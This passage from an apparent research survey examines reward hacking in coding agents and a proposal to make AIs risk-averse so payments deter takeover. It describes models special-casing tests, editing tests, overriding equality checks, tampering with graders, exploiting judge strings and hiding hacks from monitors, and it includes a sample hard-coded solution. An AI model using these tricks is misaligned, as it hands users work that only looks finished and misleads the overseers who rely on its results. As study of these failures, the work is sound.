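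Each coder had a reason to stay within its assigned part, since users often want instructions followed closely. But if every coder does so, nobody may test the whole program. Telling coders to refer safety concerns to the manager did not close the gap on the sepsis task, presumably because a coder that never runs the complete program has few concerns to refer. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a document of safety requirements.

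The experiment shows that a model can use a safeguard when working alone and omit it when another agent might take care of it. Because the models had already finished training, the experiment does not establish that rewards caused this difference.

### Agents that dislike risk

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research nonprofit Forethought, proposes training agents that themselves prefer a safe gain to a risky one, so that people could pay a misaligned AI to cooperate rather than try to seize power. This differs from selection for low variance, which acts on results and can favor an agent that has no attitude to risk.

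The recommended utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including expected future payments, and α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. With α at 0.01, the AI prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. More wealth is always better for this AI, so unlike a simple penalty on variance, the function never favors a certain zero over a chance of 10 with nothing to lose.

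Utility can never exceed 1, however much the AI gains, which is why small payments could be enough. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning it the universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires about $394. An AI that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount would want about 98 percent of the universe, because it doubts that the payment would arrive.

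Forethought suggests several ways to train a model to be risk-averse. Developers could write risk aversion into the document that describes how the model should behave, or train it on hypothetical choices. In "Resource Lottery Training," they would offer real choices, such as $4 for certain or an even chance of $10, reward the choice that fits the utility function, and let the AI spend its winnings, subject to safety checks. Training on ordinary expected reward could therefore produce a risk-averse agent without selecting for low variance.

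Another method adds payments to existing training tasks so that an AI with this utility function would maximize its average score. With α at 0.01, for example, a developer could pay $69 for a full score and $29 for half. The AI would then get the same expected utility from a guaranteed half score as from an even chance of a full score or nothing.

Some models may already be slightly risk-averse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5 percent of a gamble's expected value for certainty at low stakes and about 15 percent at $10 million. Two open-weight models were close to risk-neutral at every scale. The paper suggests that the pattern could come from human examples or from post-training, but does not settle which. The risk aversion it found is far weaker than the proposed function would produce. Under that function, an even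 chance of $10 million or nothing is worth only $69 when α is 0.01.

The proposal offers little protection against extremely powerful systems, because no payment is enough if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to keep their promise. If α is too high, the AI may prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to earning a larger but less certain payment. An AI that is risk-averse about human welfare might also refuse a very useful instruction because it slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe, so Forethought advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximizing welfare.

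Preferring a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe also looks unreasonable, and a capable AI might abandon the preference after reasoning about it. Forethought replies that these preferences are consistent with the standard axioms of decision theory, and that repeating a gamble many times does not make it more attractive to an agent that has them.

The largest uncertainty is whether risk aversion learned from small gambles would hold when an AI had a real chance to take over. Forethought proposes training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. It reports that in early experiments the preference carried over to astronomical stakes substantially but imperfectly. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also made models with 9 to 31 billion parameters risk-averse in situations unlike those in training. It leaves open whether the resulting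 preferences are coherent enough for payments to secure the models' cooperation.

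## Specialist shortcuts: when training favors exploiting the usual case

Developers often build training tasks for coding agents from real bugs by rolling a project back to before the fix. If the project's stored history still includes later versions, an agent can find the real fix there and copy it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) investigates this shortcut. The copied fix passes the tests, but copying doesn't help a user with a new bug that nobody has fixed yet.

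Copying the fix is a specialist shortcut, meaning a behavior that scores well under the conditions common in training but fails at something the user asked for when those conditions change. A model trained only on Python may be useless for Java, but that is legitimate specialization if its users only want Python. Conditional checking also differs from a shortcut, because an agent that checks after a warning takes more care with unusual tasks. A developer can tell these behaviors apart by changing the condition but keeping the request the same. For example, if the developer deletes the later history, an agent that can fix bugs will still succeed.

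### When specialists win

In Starrfelt and Kokko's wet-and-dry example, if each plant meets its own conditions, the wet-year specialist beats the generalist once more than 46 percent of conditions are wet. If all the plants share the same weather each year, the threshold rises to 53 percent. When 90 percent of conditions are wet, the specialist wins easily in both cases. The generalist loses because it does worse than the wet-year specialist in wet conditions. If it did as well as each specialist in that specialist's best conditions, no specialist could beat it.

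A coding agent that writes a real solution is like the generalist. Its solution works on any input, but takes more effort and may be beyond the agent's ability. An agent that special-cases, writing code only for the inputs in the tests, is like the specialist.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded a case of this while training models on programming puzzles. The task was to count the ways of coloring a grid with three colors so that neighboring cells differ. The prompt showed a few example tests, and passing those was enough for full reward. This is a shortened version of the model's answer:

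```python
def count_colorings(rows, columns):
    examples = {(1, 1): 3, (1, 2): 6, (5, 5): 580986}
    return examples.get((rows, columns), 0)
```

The function is right for only three grids. Such blatant special-casing was rare at first, when most of the wrong programs that passed the example tests were failed attempts to solve the task, but it eventually dominated training.

A developer can discourage special-casing by adding hidden tests with other inputs. Suppose a share d of the training tasks has hidden tests, which always catch the shortcut. On the other tasks, the shortcut passes with probability v. An honest solution passes with probability q on every task, and its extra effort lowers the score by k. The shortcut stops paying when

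d > 1 − (q − k)/v

| Training tasks | q | k | v | Share with hidden tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 0.02 | 100% | 7% |
| Easy, with a heavy length penalty | 95% | 0.20 | 100% | 25% |
| Moderate | 70% | 0.02 | 100% | 32% |
| Hard | 30% | 0.02 | 100% | 72% |
| Hard, with a less reliable shortcut | 30% | 0.02 | 50% | 44% |

Hidden tests on half the tasks would therefore be enough for easy and moderate tasks but not for hard ones, where solving the task honestly earns so little reward. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't tell which tasks have hidden tests. If it can, it does best by solving those tasks honestly and special-casing the rest, however few they are.

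Many tasks in actual use have weak tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug fixes. For 22.4 percent of them, an attacker found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix, and a stronger attacker raised this to 57.8 percent. Rajan also estimated that, of 873 successful-looking runs used to train an open coding agent, 6.9 percent produced wrong fixes that passed the tests. Training would reinforce these fixes even if they were not deliberate shortcuts.

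### Tests that contradict the task

Shortcuts are often hard to tell from honest mistakes. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this in *ImpossibleBench* by making tasks that no honest solution can pass. They changed the tests in existing coding tasks to conflict with the written description. In the "one-off" version, a test expects one wrong value, such as 3 where the right count is 2. In the "conflicting" version, two tests demand different results for the same input. They told agents to follow the description and to stop if the tests were flawed, so any pass counted as cheating.

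GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of short, self-contained puzzles with a one-off change. Models used four methods to cheat. They special-cased the tests, edited them, redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded, or counted how often a function had run so that it could give different answers to the same input.

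Small changes to the setup made a large difference:

- **Wording.** On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 percent under the strictest one. For o3, the strictest prompt still left a rate of 33 percent.
- **Access to tests.** Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Read-only tests avoided most of that loss but left special-casing possible.
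- **A way out.** When agents could flag a task for a human and stop, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

The last result connects shortcuts with deference. If an agent has no acceptable way to report that a task is impossible, it may only be able to appear successful by cheating.

ImpossibleBench measures finished models, so it doesn't show how they acquired these habits. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used the benchmark's tasks to test the effect of training. The researchers trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, on coding tasks with exploitable graders, and did the same with versions of the model that had first learned a set of rules or values. That earlier character training did not prevent reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task.

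The consequences can extend beyond coding. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) discusses a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) that reward hacking in production training can generalize into broader misalignment. Deng and colleagues, citing Baker and colleagues (2025), warn that if training penalizes the hacks a monitor detects, models may learn to hide their hacking from the monitor.

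### Rates in 2026 models

Anthropic runs its own tests with impossible coding tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model hacked 37.5 percent of the tasks, or 20.0 percent when instructed not to in the prompt. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0 percent, or 37.5 percent with the instruction.

Later models cheat less on some outside tests, but this is hard to interpret. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on "honeypot" tasks, which contain a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on average, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next-lowest model. In one task where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut its rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate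 only from 57 to 53 percent.

Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a benchmark task that was not a honeypot. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but they suggest that a model can learn to use shortcuts selectively, much as it can learn to check selectively. If so, a low rate of shortcuts on obvious tests may be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

Researchers can deliberately create such a split through training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models learned arithmetic puzzles with a grader they could tamper with, and a sentence in the training prompt hinted that they could. They exploited the loophole in nearly every training rollout, but almost never did so after the researchers removed the sentence.

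### Changing the grader

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a weak grader can cause shortcuts. Models in the study had to find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "eastbound trains have a red car." A weak grader checked only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter grader renamed the trains before checking, so that a list of names would fail but a real rule would still work.

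Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with a weak grader and the other with a strict one. A gap between the two graders' scores appeared partway through training for the copy trained with the weak grader and kept growing, while for the other copy it stayed near zero.

Better tests do not always make so much difference. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared models trained on 250 small Python tasks, with an average of about 3 tests each, to models trained on the same tasks with about 105 tests each. After 400 steps, the smaller test sets inflated the reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points, and the share of wrong programs that earned reward did not grow during training.

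One possible reason is that each wrong program passed the tests for only one task. Li and colleagues studied this possibility with a tiny model that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. Their grader accepted the right answer and exactly one wrong answer to each problem, so its error rate stayed fixed. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. The averages over ten runs were:

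| | Accepted answers that were wrong | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| After training, a different wrong answer for each problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| After training, one wrong answer for all problems | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The 16.0 percent figure is uncertain, because one of the ten runs reached 56 percent and the median was 11 percent. The contrast was much sharper with sampled GRPO. The share of accepted answers that were wrong fell by about 10 percentage points when the wrong answers differed and rose by 66 points when they were shared.

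This happens because all the problems update the same parameters. If a wrong answer counts as correct on only one problem, updates from the other 63 make it less likely on every problem. If it counts as correct on all of them, no updates make it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered.

Which errors a developer removes can therefore matter more than how many. In another experiment, the grader accepted both a shared wrong answer and separate ones. Removing the shared answer led to 98.7 percent accuracy, compared with 90.9 percent after removing an equal number of separate ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. However, the model was far smaller than a real language model, and the learning rate also affected whether training increased or reduced the use of wrong answers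 overall.

### Which shortcut spreads, and when

Which shortcut spreads first depends on how often the model tries it as well as how often the grader accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with language models as judges. Some of these judges accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each such string, the researchers calculated

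exposure = rollouts per step × chance that the model writes it × chance that the judge accepts it

With 256 rollouts per step, a string that the model writes 2 percent of the time and the judge accepts 60 percent of the time earns about three rewards per step. At least one string took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first to do so had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

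The model almost never wrote these strings on its own, and it adopted none of them unless Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning examples. For other shortcuts, a smaller share of examples can be enough. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models imitated a set of examples, 1.2 percent of which contained hacking. Two of the six models began to hack within 100 steps of reward training, and their real performance collapsed.

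Problem difficulty also mattered. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the model. In seven pairs, the model adopted a string only on the hard problems, and the reverse never happened. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of the model's answers to hard problems and 61 to 67 percent of its answers to easy ones. A string that passes 60 percent of the time is therefore a great improvement on hard problems but not on easy ones, as the hidden-test calculation predicts.

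Other studies also found more shortcuts on harder tasks. Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in the easier half of their tasks and 458 in the harder half. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five finished models on games and found that, in most cases, hacking became more common as difficulty increased.

The training schedule affects how soon a shortcut takes over. Deng and colleagues ran 325 training runs, most with a loophole that let the model write its own tests. Hacking reached half of all rollouts sooner when they sampled more rollouts per problem, probably because a rare hack then turned up sooner. Hacking also tended to take over sooner when easy problems came first. They suggest this order leaves the hard problems for the end, with few correct solutions to compete with the hacks. Putting the same problems in orders chosen with a simulator delayed the takeover by 96.6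 percent on average.

### When reasoning gives way to guessing

A model can also take a shortcut by giving up reasoning. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two seven-billion-parameter models on yes-or-no judgments from Netflix, such as whether a user's query was sensitive. The reward depended only on matching human annotators' labels.

After about 70 steps of GRPO, responses became much shorter. Dong and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". They argue that the model found that guessing a label earned at least as much reward as working toward one. For the Qwen model on two of the four tasks, the scores were as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives both labels equal weight:

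| | Sensitive queries | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, without reasoning | 0.748 | 0.544 |
| Before training, with reasoning | 0.805 | 0.539 |
| After GRPO | 0.749 | 0.519 |
| After GRPO with a bonus for length | 0.851 | 0.572 |

The bonus went only to correct answers below a length limit. When the researchers rewarded length unconditionally, the model filled its entire context with nonsense and scored 0.210 on the first task.

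The token savings can't fully explain the collapse, because the plain reward ignored length. Dong and colleagues found that the model improved faster without reasoning early in training, so it may have settled on guessing before its reasoning had time to improve. An uneven mix of labels could also have contributed, though Dong and colleagues did not test this. If 90 percent of the labels were "yes", always answering "yes" would be a specialist shortcut in the strict sense, earning 90 percent of the reward but scoring only 0.47 on their scale.

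Qwen's scores fell on three of the four tasks, but the other model, Mistral, improved on all four, so subjective labels do not always lead to collapse.

### How strong is the evidence for each cause?

The causes below run roughly from the best supported to the least:

| Cause | Have researchers varied it in training? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader | Yes | Shortcuts grew under Helff and colleagues' weak grader but not their strict one; extra tests made little difference in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* |
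| Rare hazards | Yes, for unanswerable questions | Models kept answering them when they made up 0 or 1 percent of training problems |
| Hard tasks | Yes | Judge exploits took hold only on hard problems |
| Uniform tasks | Yes, in a tiny model | A wrong answer spread more when more problems accepted it |
| Time or length costs | Only partly | Experiments with length penalties measured accuracy and length, not shortcuts |
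| Aggregation rule | Only partly | Removing GRPO's division barely changed the reasoning collapse |

The evidence on rare hazards comes from Shi and colleagues' abstention experiments. None of these studies varied the share of coding tasks with hidden tests, so the thresholds calculated above are theoretical.

The aggregation rule could still matter in other settings. The h(p) curves show that some rules favor a specialist but others do not, though the experiments on those rules did not record shortcuts. Dong and colleagues tried Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, and Qwen scored 0.758 on sensitive queries, compared with 0.749 under GRPO and 0.805 before training.

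### Are faulty graders the whole explanation?

One could object, largely correctly, that all these shortcuts come from graders that accept bad work, so ideas from ecology about risk and variance add nothing. A model can't gain reward by listing trains by name if the grader rejects such lists. Average reward is also enough to explain which behavior wins in all of the experiments, without assuming a preference for steadier results.

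Variance could still matter through GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Lyu and colleagues calculated that this division makes an accepted exploit worth about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. But an exploit's average reward also exceeds that of the model's usual answers by a wider margin on hard problems. Because the researchers did not repeat the training without the division, their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Even if the division is responsible, it changes the size of updates and does not make the model averse to risk.

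But the claim about graders is too strong. Li and colleagues held the grader's error rate fixed and got very different results by changing how many problems shared an error. Lyu and colleagues got different results from the same judge by changing the difficulty of the problems.

Training can favor a shortcut even when the grader makes no mistakes. Shi and colleagues' models learned to guess at unanswerable problems because their reward training included none, and Barzdukas and colleagues' model learned to fail on questions labeled B because its reward training included no questions with that label.

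One could also call a set of tasks with such a gap a faulty grader, but that would make the objection true by definition and hide a practical difference. A developer can fix a grader that accepts bad work by making it stricter, but a stricter grader cannot penalize a failure that never occurs in training.
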